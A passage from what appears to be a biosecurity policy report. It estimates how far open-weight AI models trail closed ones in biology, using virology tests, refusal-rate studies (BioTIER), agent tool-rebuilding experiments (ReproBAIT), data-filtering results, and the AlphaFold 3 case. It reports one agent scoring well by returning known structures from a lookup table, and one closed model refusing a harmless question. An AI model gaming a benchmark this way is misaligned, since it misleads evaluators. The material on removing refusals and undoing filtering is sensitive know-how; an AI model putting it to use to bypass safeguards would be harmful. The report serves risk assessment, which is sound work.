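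The study also suggests that general scores can be a poor guide to a model's ability in biology, at least when someone has trained it for biology. Epoch AI gives the larger version of gpt-oss a general score of 140.79, well below the 145.81 of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from July 2025. Yet OpenAI thought gpt-oss might slightly raise the level of biological ability among open models.

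The newer comparison, by the safety non-profit SaferAI, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Those two closed models came out in April 2026, about two months before GLM-5.2, so the lag would be about two months even if GLM-5.2 had matched them.

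CAISI's evaluation of the same model, GLM-5.2, provides limited evidence about its ability in biology. Two of the benchmarks CAISI ran, FrontierScience and GPQA Diamond, mix biology questions with physics and chemistry. CAISI also has a private set of sensitive biological questions, which it used to measure whether a model complied and how much detail it gave. It didn't check whether the answers were correct, so a model could score highly by giving a long, confident and wrong answer.

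Government tests of newer open models have concentrated on cyber attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, but their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) did not cover biology. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) also compares its cyber ability with that of a closed model from June.

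| Estimate | Open-weight model | Lag | What the tests covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2025 | gpt-oss, specially trained | More than 3.6 months | Biology |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available each day, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule | General ability |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | General ability |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | General ability, with some biology |
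| SaferAI, reported by The Next Web | GLM-5.2 | "A few months" | Cyber and biology |

Any estimate that open-weight models trail by four or six months in biology therefore relies mostly on general tests. That is a reasonable starting point, since a model that is better at reasoning and general science will probably be better at biology too. But the lag in biology could be shorter if open developers train heavily on scientific material, or longer if they leave hazardous material out of the training data.

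### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, is the best-known test of the kind of help an access tier covers. It has 322 questions about practical work in a virology laboratory, many of which require the model to work out why an experiment went wrong. According to SecureBio, the questions cover fundamental knowledge, visual knowledge and tacit knowledge, the know-how scientists usually pick up at the bench. They focus on methods with dual-use potential and exclude general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material.

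The test is hard for people. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that its questions are meant to have no answers on the internet, and that expert virologists who could search online averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Closed models passed that level some time ago:

| Closed model | Release date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
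| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | About 61% |

*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 outscored 94% of the expert virologists on test questions from each expert's own field. A year later, GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the test, in SecureBio's pre-release assessment.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest of these models, scored about 61%, about three points above its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It also scored about 61% when SecureBio ran an updated version of the test that is harder to answer using shortcuts, which makes it less likely that the high score comes from clever guessing.

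These scores show how far closed models have come, but measuring the lag also requires an open-weight model's score on the same test. With that score, the table can be used to estimate the lag roughly. An open-weight model released in early December 2026 that scored 52% would be a little over seven months behind, because GPT-5.5 was the first model to reach that level in SecureBio's testing. One that scored 44% would be much further behind, but the exact lag would be unclear because of the large interval between the table's first two rows.

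SecureBio's public dashboard, *Trends in Biology*, is a better tool for measuring the lag in biology. It covers nine model companies and more than a dozen measures. SecureBio runs every model in the same configuration and combines the results into a Bio Capabilities Index using Epoch AI's method. Someone assessing a tier could use this index to recalculate Kimi K2.6's lag in biology and compare it directly with the model's general lag.

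One virology test doesn't represent all of biology. GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on virology and modestly higher on a test about human pathogens, but lower on molecular biology and on World-Class Biology, which tests knowledge that only a handful of experts have.

The earlier results on World-Class Biology show no sign of steady progress. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 56.2%. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, scored 57.2%, and GPT-5.5, from April, scored 53.2%. The comparison isn't exact, because the first two declined about 16% of the questions. Still, a lag in months offers no protection if closed models haven't improved in the meantime. An open model that reached GPT-5.2's level six months late, for example, would be at no disadvantage to GPT-5.5 on this test.

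### What biases the figures

A question no longer helps to tell models apart once most of them answer it correctly. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues at RAND (2026) applied item response theory to the biology tests that developers use. They found that many tasks no longer distinguished between models. Some difficult tasks still did, and recent gains were concentrated in those tasks, which researchers also think are more relevant to real-world risk.

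The item response theory formula shows how easy questions hide a gap between models. Suppose a closed model has an ability of 4 and an open model an ability of 3. On a question with a difficulty of 0, their chances of answering correctly are 98% and 95%, and a modest sample of such questions might not reveal any difference. On a question with a difficulty of 3.5, the chances are 62% and 38%. A test made up of easy questions would therefore suggest that the open model had nearly caught up.

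In CAISI's tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and the closed model Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. These scores are probably too close to the ceiling to show a gap clearly. On FrontierScience, where scores were further from the ceiling, Opus 4.8 led by 79.5% to 74.5%. Even that difference is small compared with the margins of error, so any estimate of the lag in science based on these two tests would be very imprecise.

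Saturated benchmarks make the lag look shorter than it is. The RAND finding suggests that this matters particularly for access tiers, because the tasks on which open-weight models still trail are more likely to be relevant to misuse.

Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, intentionally or not. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers do this more aggressively, which is one reason it gives for why its own estimate of the lag may be too short. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

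GLM-5.2 fits this pattern in software engineering. Z.ai placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test that CAISI wrote. It trailed GPT-5.5 by about 6 percentage points on a well-known public coding benchmark and by 36 on CAISI's private one. Some of that difference may arise because the private test is harder and so spreads the models' scores out more. Still, a lag estimated from public scores may be misleading.

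Closed models refuse more biology questions than open ones do, and evaluators have to decide how to score refusals. SecureBio often excludes the refused questions. The resulting score can mislead when a model refuses a large part of a test, because the remaining questions may be easier or harder than the test as a whole.

Suppose a closed model can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions but declines 40, mostly difficult ones, including 16 it could have answered correctly. It then gets 44 of the remaining 60 right. If the evaluator excludes the declined questions, the model scores 73%, which exaggerates its lead over open models. Counting them as wrong lowers its score to 44%, which may make open models look better than the closed one.

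In SecureBio's April results, GPT-5.5 answered nearly every question on the human pathogen test and scored 64.7%. Only Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 scored higher, but Opus 4 declined more than 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 declined 35%. The scores are therefore weak evidence that Opus 4, a model from May 2025, knew more about pathogens than GPT-5.5.

Safeguards are less likely to have distorted the virology scores. GPT-5.5 declined none of the questions on that test. SecureBio tested four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra, including one without any biological safeguards, and all of them scored between about 59% and 62%.

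The ideal comparison would use versions of both models that don't refuse. CAISI came close by testing capability with the closed models' external filters switched off, but it left in place the refusals trained into every model, including GLM-5.2.

Questions with a correct answer test only a small part of what a research assistant does, so SecureBio also tests models as agents that carry out a series of steps with software tools. In one test, the model has to reproduce a published biological AI tool from the papers that describe it. GPT-6.2 Astra achieved between 78% and 107% across these tasks, and in some cases exceeded the published baselines.

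The lag is harder to estimate from agentic tasks. SecureBio described GPT-5.5's performance on these tasks as strong but less conclusive than on knowledge tests. The model declined much of the work in a protein design exercise, which left few results to compare. It also made simple tool errors unrelated to biology, such as indenting a Python script incorrectly.

Evidence from cybersecurity suggests that open models trail further on long tasks. UK AISI found in July that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier on narrow cyber tasks, but only one from seven months earlier on longer simulated attacks. Those figures can't be applied directly to biology, but a long biological project also requires a model to keep track of earlier results and recover from mistakes. Question-and-answer tests therefore probably understate how far open models trail on such projects.

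Images may add to the difference, since part of the virology test depends on interpreting what a scientist would see in the laboratory. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses questions about photographs of furniture assembly. This is weak evidence about biology, because interpreting those photographs is very different from interpreting cell cultures.

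**Release dates and unreleased models.** Measuring from the closed model's public release to the open model's announcement understates the lag. Developers finish models before they release them, and SecureBio began testing GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before each came out. Open developers may also announce a model before anyone can download it. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 but planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Someone assessing a tier should measure from when approved users get the restricted model to when the public can download an equivalent.

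Closed developers also keep some of their strongest models from the public. Epoch AI's index includes only models with enough public benchmark results, so it may leave out models available only through an access tier. In June, any bias from omitting GPT-Rosalind was probably small, because its lead over the public GPT-5.5 was modest. The bias would grow if OpenAI or another developer restricted a much stronger model to an access tier.

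### A working range

Except for leaving out refused questions, these biases mostly make the lag look shorter than it is, so Epoch AI's four months is better treated as a lower estimate than as a central one. Epoch AI's stricter rule and CAISI's separate method both support six months, and results from private benchmarks make eight months plausible. Four to eight months is a sensible assumption for biology until someone publishes a lag from biological tests of the newest open models, though SaferAI's result for GLM-5.2 is a reason not to rule out a shorter lag.

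The virology scores show roughly how large a gap in ability this range implies. The best closed score rose from 52% to about 61% between April and November 2026. If it had risen in a straight line, it would have been about 56% in early August. An open-weight model four months behind would therefore score about 56% in early December, five points below GPT-6.2 Astra. A model seven months behind would score close to GPT-5.5's 52%, nine points below Astra. These figures are approximate because the best score actually rose in steps, and they assume that the general lag holds in virology.

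The best open-weight model would still outscore human experts even if its lag were much longer. At a full year behind, it would match the best closed model of December 2025, which must have scored at least the 43.8% that o3 reached in April 2025. That is about twice the average score of expert virologists in their own specialities. On this kind of written troubleshooting, the restricted model's advantage is probably a gap between two scores that are both far above the experts'.

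## How long biological design models stay restricted

A lag of four to eight months is a reasonable assumption for language models, which come from companies with very large budgets. Biological design models need a separate estimate because universities build most of them, training usually costs far less, and developers often publish their methods and data. Someone denied access to a restricted design model might download a similar one from an academic group or rebuild the restricted one with a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs software.

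### Few design models have any safeguard

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (2026) catalogues 1,196 models released after September 2024, nearly all of them specialised for biology. About 58% of them have public code for running the model, 46% have public training data, 28% have public training code and 23% have public weights. Developers offer only 3.8% solely through a hosted service, the arrangement an access tier depends on.

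The 23% figure is surprisingly low, since UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes specialised biology models as typically open-weight. But developers rarely withhold weights for biosecurity reasons. Epoch AI, which counts access restrictions as a safeguard, found documented safeguards of any kind in only 1.4% (about 17) of the models that aren't frontier language models. Many of the rest have public code and data, so a competent team could train its own copy.

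*Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) reported an earlier Epoch AI survey in which fewer than 3% of over 360 biological models had any safeguard. That survey is the source of a widely repeated statistic, sometimes quoted as 3% of 375 tools. The newer survey's overall figure is similar, at 3.2%, but more than half of the models with safeguards are frontier language models.

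Many of the 97% of biology models without documented safeguards have no obvious use in an attack, and Villalobos and Atanasov found that the most capable models tended to have more safeguards. The surveys also count only the safeguards that developers documented, and they don't test whether those safeguards work. Still, they show that a developer who restricts a design model is one of very few in the field to do so.

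### Training is cheap, but data may not be

Epoch AI found that the largest training runs for specialised biology models used about a hundredth of the computing power of frontier AI training. The most expensive cost millions of dollars, and the cheapest needed roughly a day on a single processor. About one in five developers avoided most of that cost by adapting an existing model.

The data for a biological model can cost much more than the computing power to train it. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black) estimates that AlphaFold 2 cost around $1 million to train at 2021 prices and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. AlphaFold 2 learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures that took scientists decades and about $12 billion to build. Epoch AI thinks the supply and quality of data limit biological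 models more than computing power does.

But expensive data makes a model hard to copy only if other people can't get the data. The Protein Data Bank is free to download, so a team copying AlphaFold 2 needs $50,000 rather than $12 billion.

### How long AlphaFold 3 stayed ahead

Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. Unlike AlphaFold 2, it also predicted how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA and potential drugs. DeepMind offered it through a website and withheld the code. More than 1,000 scientists signed a protest letter, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*, and some complained that they couldn't test or reproduce the results.

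| Date | Event | Months since publication |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | DeepMind publishes AlphaFold 3 without code | 0 |
| November 2024 | DeepMind releases the code for non-commercial use | 6 |
| November 2024 | Researchers at MIT release Boltz-1, with open code and weights | 6 |
| January 2025 | The Chinese company ByteDance releases Protenix | 8 |
| February 2026 | ByteDance releases Protenix-v1 | 21 |
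| March 2026 | The OpenFold Consortium publishes OpenFold3's training data alongside its code and weights | 22 |

DeepMind made AlphaFold 3 more open in November 2024, as Callaway (2024) reported for *Nature* in *AI protein-prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, but it still restricted access to the weights. In *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, Goddard (2024) told fellow users on 11 November that they had to submit a form and wait two or three days for approval to get the weights. Boltz-1 came out the same month with no such requirement, and MIT News covered it in December in *Researchers introduce Boltz-1, open-source model predicting biomolecular structures*. According to Righetti and colleagues, three graduate students had built the model in four months.

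Boltz-1 came close to AlphaFold 3 at release. *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* reported that AlphaFold 3 was slightly more accurate on average, probably because it handled DNA and RNA better. On how proteins bind to each other and to small molecules, the differences were within the margin of error. However, 57% of Boltz-1's top predictions broke at least one rule of physical chemistry, compared with about 42% for AlphaFold 3. A revised version, Boltz-1x, cut that rate to 3%.

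Open models took longer to match AlphaFold 3 fully. ByteDance describes Protenix-v1 as the first open model to beat AlphaFold 3 across diverse benchmarks with the same training-data cutoff, model scale and computing budget per prediction, according to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026). The OpenFold Consortium, an open-source collaboration, called its March version competitive with AlphaFold 3 on most of the molecule types it evaluated, and its software page lists full parity as a goal for the final version.

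The older open models never caught up with AlphaFold 3 on some specialised tasks. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches*, from July 2026, shows that AlphaFold 3 generally outperforms Boltz-1 and Chai-1, both 2024 reproductions, at predicting how antibodies and immune-cell receptors recognise their targets. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction*, from the same month, describes Boltz-2 as better than Boltz-1 but still slightly worse than AlphaFold 3.

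AlphaFold 3's lead lasted about six months for common uses and 21 months or more for the hardest ones. An assessor who cares about one ability should use the lag for that ability, because a model could match AlphaFold 3's average score long before it matched AlphaFold 3 on that ability.

AlphaFold 3 was also unusually easy to overtake. DeepMind had described the method in detail, the structures it was trained on were public, and thousands of scientists wanted an open version. An obscure tool might stay ahead for years because nobody bothers to copy it. Coding agents could change that by making copying easy enough that a single interested person would do it.

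### Can an AI agent rebuild a published tool?

In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested this for UK AISI and SecureBio. They gave coding agents a description of a biological AI tool and asked them to build and train a working version. Each agent had 12 hours on one graphics processor and no internet access. It received suitable training data and either the abstract or the full text of the tool's scientific paper.

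A separate computer then scored the result on one measure of the tool's performance. The score, called reproduction fidelity, is a percentage of the original's score on the same measure:

**Reproduction fidelity = 100 × (score of the rebuilt tool ÷ score of the original tool)**

Two of the four agents used closed models (Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two used open-weight models (Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T). Each agent made three attempts per tool with the abstract and three with the paper. The table gives the best attempt, since someone who wanted a tool would probably try several times and keep the best version. It leaves out attempts that didn't train a real model.

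| Tool | Function tested | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unnamed closed-source tool | Generating valid drug-like molecules | 101.8% | 101.4% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN | Finding a protein sequence to fit a given shape | 112.5% | 97.7% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3 | Generating new protein shapes | 60.0% | 54.7% | $31.24 |

An agent can score above 100% without building a better tool, because it could concentrate on the one measure that counted, while the original developers wanted their tools to do several things well. The measure for the closed-source tool was also too easy to show differences between the agents, and a chemically valid molecule may have no useful biological effect.

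Another weakness of the ProteinMPNN result is that the agents may have seen the tool's code in training, because it has been public since 2022. An automated check found clear or suggestive signs of recall in 17 of the 24 attempts, compared with only three of 24 for the closed-source tool. The closed-source result is therefore more relevant to a restricted model, even though its measure was easy.

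No agent clearly rebuilt RFdiffusion3, the most complex tool. GPT-5.6 Sol scored as high as 105%, but by returning known protein structures from a lookup table, which Muthupandiyan and colleagues count as a failure. Claude Opus 5 did train models, but its two best produced shapes that almost entirely lacked a structural pattern common in natural proteins. The original developers' training code scored zero when it ran for the same 12 hours, so the failures may partly reflect too little computing time.

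SecureBio's November assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra also used ReproBAIT, and an unreleased version without biological safeguards scored 78% to 107%. If the tasks included RFdiffusion3, even the lowest score was well above October's best real attempt to rebuild it. However, a lookup table can also score highly on that tool, so these scores alone don't show that an agent has rebuilt it.

For simple tools, these results greatly weaken the case for publishing a method but withholding the weights. Once the paper and suitable data are available, a capable user may need only a night of computing and about $20 to reproduce the weights. The "best open alternative" in the formula for a tier's protection therefore has to include tools people can build as well as those they can download.

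Restricting the coding agents wouldn't fully solve this. The closed model Claude Fable 5 refused the work when Muthupandiyan and colleagues tried to include it, but the open-weight model Kimi K3 reached 97.7% on ProteinMPNN.

Keeping the details of a method secret may not help much either. On ProteinMPNN, the agents averaged 84.5% with only the abstract and 92.2% with the full paper. This is weak evidence, because the agents may have learned about ProteinMPNN in training and not needed the paper. A method never described publicly would be a harder test.

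The agents also never had to find or create training data, because the experimenters supplied it. ReproBAIT therefore shows how little protection withholding code and weights can give when the data is available, but it didn't test cases where the data is unavailable.

### Leaving dangerous data out of training

Developers can also release a model openly after leaving hazardous data out of its training, hoping it will be useful for most of biology but poor at the tasks that worry them. The Arc Institute, a research organisation, did this with Evo 2, a model of genomes. The institute left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, other animals and plants.

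*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) found that excluding viral genomes from training did not reliably keep the ability out of the model. Further training quickly restored some of it, and this recovery carried over well between closely related viruses but much less well between more distant groups. The paper also found signs that the model had some relevant knowledge before the further training, even though it had never seen the excluded genomes.

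Those experiments couldn't show how good Evo 2 would have been if its developers had left nothing out of its training data. To make that kind of comparison, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained protein models from scratch with and without viral proteins in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

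Exclusion worked well as long as no one tried to undo it. It made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and barely changed their performance on other proteins. The effect also grew with model size. Maiwald and colleagues found that scaling up the filtered models improved their predictions of mutation effects in non-viral proteins 99% as much as scaling up the unfiltered models did. For viral proteins, the improvement was only 36% as large.

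But further training on the excluded proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. That figure excludes the work of finding and preparing the data, though most of the data for this kind of model is already public. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models.

Skill is also becoming less of an obstacle. One of the three GovAI researchers, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used a coding agent to retrain Evo 2 over a weekend. The retrained model was better at predicting the viruses in its new training data, but its improvement on a small set of other viruses was not statistically significant. Righetti and colleagues published the result because they considered the risk low. Other public models were already better than the retrained Evo 2 at some tasks relevant to misuse.

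All of these studies measured how well models predict biological data, which is very different from measuring the ability to cause harm. They do show that when a developer publishes the weights and the excluded data is also public, data exclusion adds a small cost and a delay for anyone determined to undo it. For language models, data exclusion also raises the question of whether an open model is a usable substitute.

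### Restricting the data itself

If the excluded data weren't available, nobody could retrain the model on it. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, want to control the most hazardous new data before AI developers can get it. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what a model could learn from the data:

| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
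|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not covered below, which is the vast majority of biology |
| BDL-1 | The general make-up of viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| BDL-2 | Traits that matter for pandemics in animals |
| BDL-3 | Traits that make viruses more harmful to people |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural forms |

Data at the lowest level would have no restrictions, and controls would tighten at higher levels. For especially sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues favour trusted research environments, which are secure computing facilities where approved scientists bring their code to the data and take away only checked results. Scientists would also be unable to remove the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data.

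The proposal assumes that a model needs data closely related to the ability in question. The protein experiments partly support this. When Maiwald and colleagues left out only some viral families, performance fell mostly on those families. The Evo 2 results are less encouraging because related viruses could partly substitute for excluded ones. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already use genetic sequences alone to predict how well viruses replicate and survive. If models can learn the dangerous traits from public sequences, restricting experimental results will achieve less than the framework assumes.

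It also assumes that no equivalent dataset is already public, which is why Bloomfield and colleagues concentrate on newly created data. A rule can't recall the viral sequences that scientists have shared for decades, so BDL-1 would probably have little effect on what today's models can learn. The framework is more useful at the upper levels, where the data comes from experiments that are expensive to repeat. Even there, a laboratory in a country without such rules could run similar experiments and publish the results.

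Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a significant outbreak. Health agencies and vaccine developers would need the data quickly, but the copies they made would still exist after the outbreak ended.

These controls could make open models safer to publish. Developers have less reason to withhold a model that never learned an ability if nobody outside a secure facility can get the data needed to teach it. The burden would then fall on scientists who need the restricted data, a much smaller group than everyone who uses design models.

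### Restricting the model by its level of risk

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), proposes sorting tools into four risk levels according to how much they could help with misuse. Developers would release only the lowest level fully and openly. For the other three, users would have to show that they were legitimate, though the checks could be lighter if the developer hosted the tool and kept control of it. EvolutionaryScale already does something similar with its protein model ESM3, which it hosts itself while letting academics download only a smaller version.

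Carter and Butchello also distinguish what a developer gives away by releasing each part of a model. Code reveals the design but is not useful without data. Code and training data together let a skilled user with enough computing power create an equivalent model. Code and weights together give a user the model's full ability immediately.

A developer may still be able to manage access after releasing code and data if the model is prohibitively expensive to train. That may be true of the largest design models, but it is a poor assumption for most of the field. Many university groups could afford to train a model that costs $50,000, and agents rebuilt the two simpler ReproBAIT tools for less than $20 an attempt.

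NTI's levels describe how dangerous a tool is. A tool's level stays the same when someone publishes an equivalent, even though vetting the original tool's users then prevents much less harm. A developer could use NTI's framework to decide whether a tool is dangerous enough to restrict, but would still have to check how long the restriction could last.

### A test for restricting a design model

Restricting a biological design model reduces risk as long as nobody has released an equivalent and at least one input needed to build one (the data, the computing power or an unpublished method) is hard to obtain or reproduce. Someone who knows the method and can afford the training still can't copy the model without its data, unless other data works nearly as well.

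A model should count as hard to reproduce only if it is hard for the most capable group that would publish a copy. The person the tier is meant to stop may have no money and little skill, but can download what others have built. Even if DeepMind's vetting had kept AlphaFold 3's weights from such a person indefinitely, it would have made little difference to most uses once three students had finished Boltz-1.

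Computing power is therefore a temporary barrier. Righetti and colleagues estimate that the cost of training AlphaFold 2 fell by as much as a factor of 20 in five years, which means it halved about every 14 months. At that rate, a training run that costs $5 million today would cost $50,000 in a little under eight years. An open competitor with $5 million could publish a copy much sooner. But Righetti and colleagues also estimate that the computing power used for leading biological models grows two to four times a year, so the newest models could stay expensive to copy even as older ones become cheap.

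Keeping a method unpublished is hard to rely on for long. Academic developers need to publish to get credit, and other scientists can object strongly when they can't check a result, as they did with AlphaFold 3. Another group can also develop a similar method independently.

Restrictions could last longest for models trained on unpublished data. Suppose a company trains a design model on thousands of expensive measurements that it has never shared, and no public dataset is a good substitute. Even with the company's code, a competitor would have to repeat the experiments, which could take years, and vetting the model's users would be worthwhile in the meantime. If the company then published the measurements to satisfy a scientific journal, the protection would last only until someone retrained the model and shared it.

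## Whether the open model is a usable substitute

People outside a tier can probably download a language model that does about as well on tests as closed models did four to eight months ago. But the tests are run by evaluators who know how to use a model, and the scores often leave out questions the model refuses to answer. A would-be misuser needs a model that will answer their questions, somewhere to run it and enough skill to get good answers from it. Some of the people a tier excludes will get the withheld help anyway, so the comparison also needs to account for how well the tier restricts access.

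### What open-weight models refuse

SecureBio's BioTIER gives the broadest comparison of refusals. Marshall and colleagues ran each of its 542 prompts ten times on 52 models from ten developers. The table shows how often some of those models refused the 398 prompts in the top two bands, which a model should refuse to answer for members of the public.

| Model | Type | Hazardous prompts refused | Repeat run, July 2026 |
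|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 96.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | Closed | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open-weight | 47.1% | – |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 33.4% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open-weight | 5.6% | – |

gpt-oss-120b had the highest refusal rate of any open-weight model, but some closed models didn't refuse much more often. By July, GPT-5.5 was giving the public almost half of the answers that BioTIER's policy would withhold from them. For some questions, the best publicly available alternative to a restricted model may therefore be another company's closed model.

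Newer closed models also vary in how often they refuse hazardous prompts. SecureBio found in November that Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the hazardous prompts, while Grok 4.7's refusal rate fell from 88.5% to about 80% in a month because of changes to its filters. A trusted-access tier withholds less from the public whenever the developer loosens the filters on its public model, even if the tier's own rules stay the same.

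The published rates combine the two hazardous bands, which total 398 prompts, but we can still calculate the minimum number each model answered in the more dangerous band, Catastrophe Avoidance, which has 249. On average, gpt-oss-120b refused about 187 of the 398, so it answered at least 62 of the Catastrophe Avoidance prompts, or a quarter, even if all its refusals were in that band. By the same reasoning, GLM-5.2 answered at least 116, or nearly half. Marshall and colleagues would withhold these answers even from verified researchers.

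Someone looking for a cooperative model doesn't need to try many. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 prompts in most of its runs, and a group of six models together answered only 388. On one topic, which Marshall and colleagues don't name, most models answered every prompt and even the four strictest answered many. Restricting a new model's answers on that topic would withhold very little.

However, BioTIER measures how often models answer, whether or not the answers are correct. DeepSeek-V3.1 is an older model, and the more capable GLM-5.2 refused six times as often. A person who uses open models as published may therefore have to choose between a model that refuses less often and a more capable one, but someone who can remove a model's refusals does not.

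CAISI compared GLM-5.2, set up as it would be on a private server, with the public versions of American closed models, including their filters. GLM-5.2 complied with more of the sensitive biology requests and gave more detail. It complied with fewer requests than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, which fits its position in BioTIER. CAISI treats the result as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because it didn't test a copy with the refusals removed.

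SaferAI's test appears to contradict the other two. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks. The results probably differ because the tests used different kinds of requests. In CAISI's cyber tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten long technical tasks. A model may behave the same way in biology, refusing an alarming question but carrying out work that looks like ordinary research.

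SaferAI also found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused too consistently to complete the cyber benchmark, but this doesn't show that a closed model would have refused the biology tasks. SaferAI's result is therefore good evidence that GLM-5.2 cooperates, but it does little to establish a gap between open and closed models in biology.

None of these tests shows whether the open model's answers are as useful as the closed model's. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a very small test that does. A molecular biologist graded the models' answers to a question about a technique for preparing patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 declined the question on biosecurity grounds, while all four open-weight models answered. The best two, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 85%, against 75% for the closed model Claude Opus 5. The test used only one harmless question and one grader,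 and Kimi K3 scored only 75% at a lower effort setting. But it illustrates how a strict closed model can be less useful than a weaker open one to somebody who isn't approved.

### What it takes to run an open model

A very large open-weight model won't run on a home computer. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and is a 1.51-terabyte download (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). CAISI ran a compressed version that uses one byte per parameter, which still needs about 753 gigabytes of memory for the parameters alone. An Nvidia H200, one of the chips CAISI used, has 141 gigabytes, so this version needs at least six.

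CAISI used cloud servers, which others can also rent. Assuming a chip costs $3 an hour, eight would cost $24 an hour, or $960 for a 40-hour week. Many individuals and almost any organised group could afford that. Setting up the machines takes some computing skill, though a coding agent could do much of the work.

Most users can avoid the cost and setup of running the model themselves by paying a company that already hosts it. The whole bede.im comparison, including the closed models, used such a service and cost $4.59. DeepSeek V4 Pro's full answer cost five cents. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 costs as little as a quarter as much as comparable closed models for coding and similar work. These low prices give ordinary users a reason to learn about open models, which makes a would-be misuser more likely to have heard of them.

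But hosting also restores some of the control that the developer gave up by publishing the weights. The host can see users' questions, keep records and add filters. CAISI avoided hosted services for this comparison and warned that tests run through them might give different results, especially for safeguards. The protection depends on the host, and because GLM-5.2's licence lets any company offer the model, a user who finds one host too strict can look for a laxer one.

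The easiest way to use a large open model leaves a record with someone else, and using one privately takes more money and skill. How much this matters depends on the person, since the same person may not have both training in biology and experience running a server.

| Type of actor | Running a large model privately | Using a hosted open model |
|---|---|---|
| Lone beginner | Setup would probably stop many | Easy, but the host may filter or keep records |
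| Lone person with computing skills | Feasible with modest funds | Easy, and can switch to a private copy |
| Organised group | Can pool money and skills | Little need for it |
| State programme | No real obstacle | Little need for it |
| Insider with tier access | Unnecessary, since the restricted model is available | Unnecessary |

These entries are judgements, since no study has measured how many people in each group would manage it. They suggest that the friction mostly affects lone beginners, who are also the least likely to finish a difficult laboratory project, and does little to stop groups with money and time.

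The Counterfactual says that removing a model's refusals takes moderate effort, but that beginners don't have to do it because other people already publish altered copies. Judging the model's answers is harder, since beginners may not notice when it is wrong. They may also be unable to describe what went wrong in an experiment. GLM-5.2 can't help much with this because it accepts only text, so a user can't show it a photograph. Z.ai hasn't published the weights of its latest image-reading model.

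People without trusted access can still use public closed models. Almost all closed models answer almost all of BioTIER's harmless biology questions, so an open model has to replace only the help that the restricted model gives and public models refuse. This weakens the argument that an open model must be good at everything before it undermines a tier. But a would-be misuser may still use a closed model for the rest, on a service where somebody can see what they ask.

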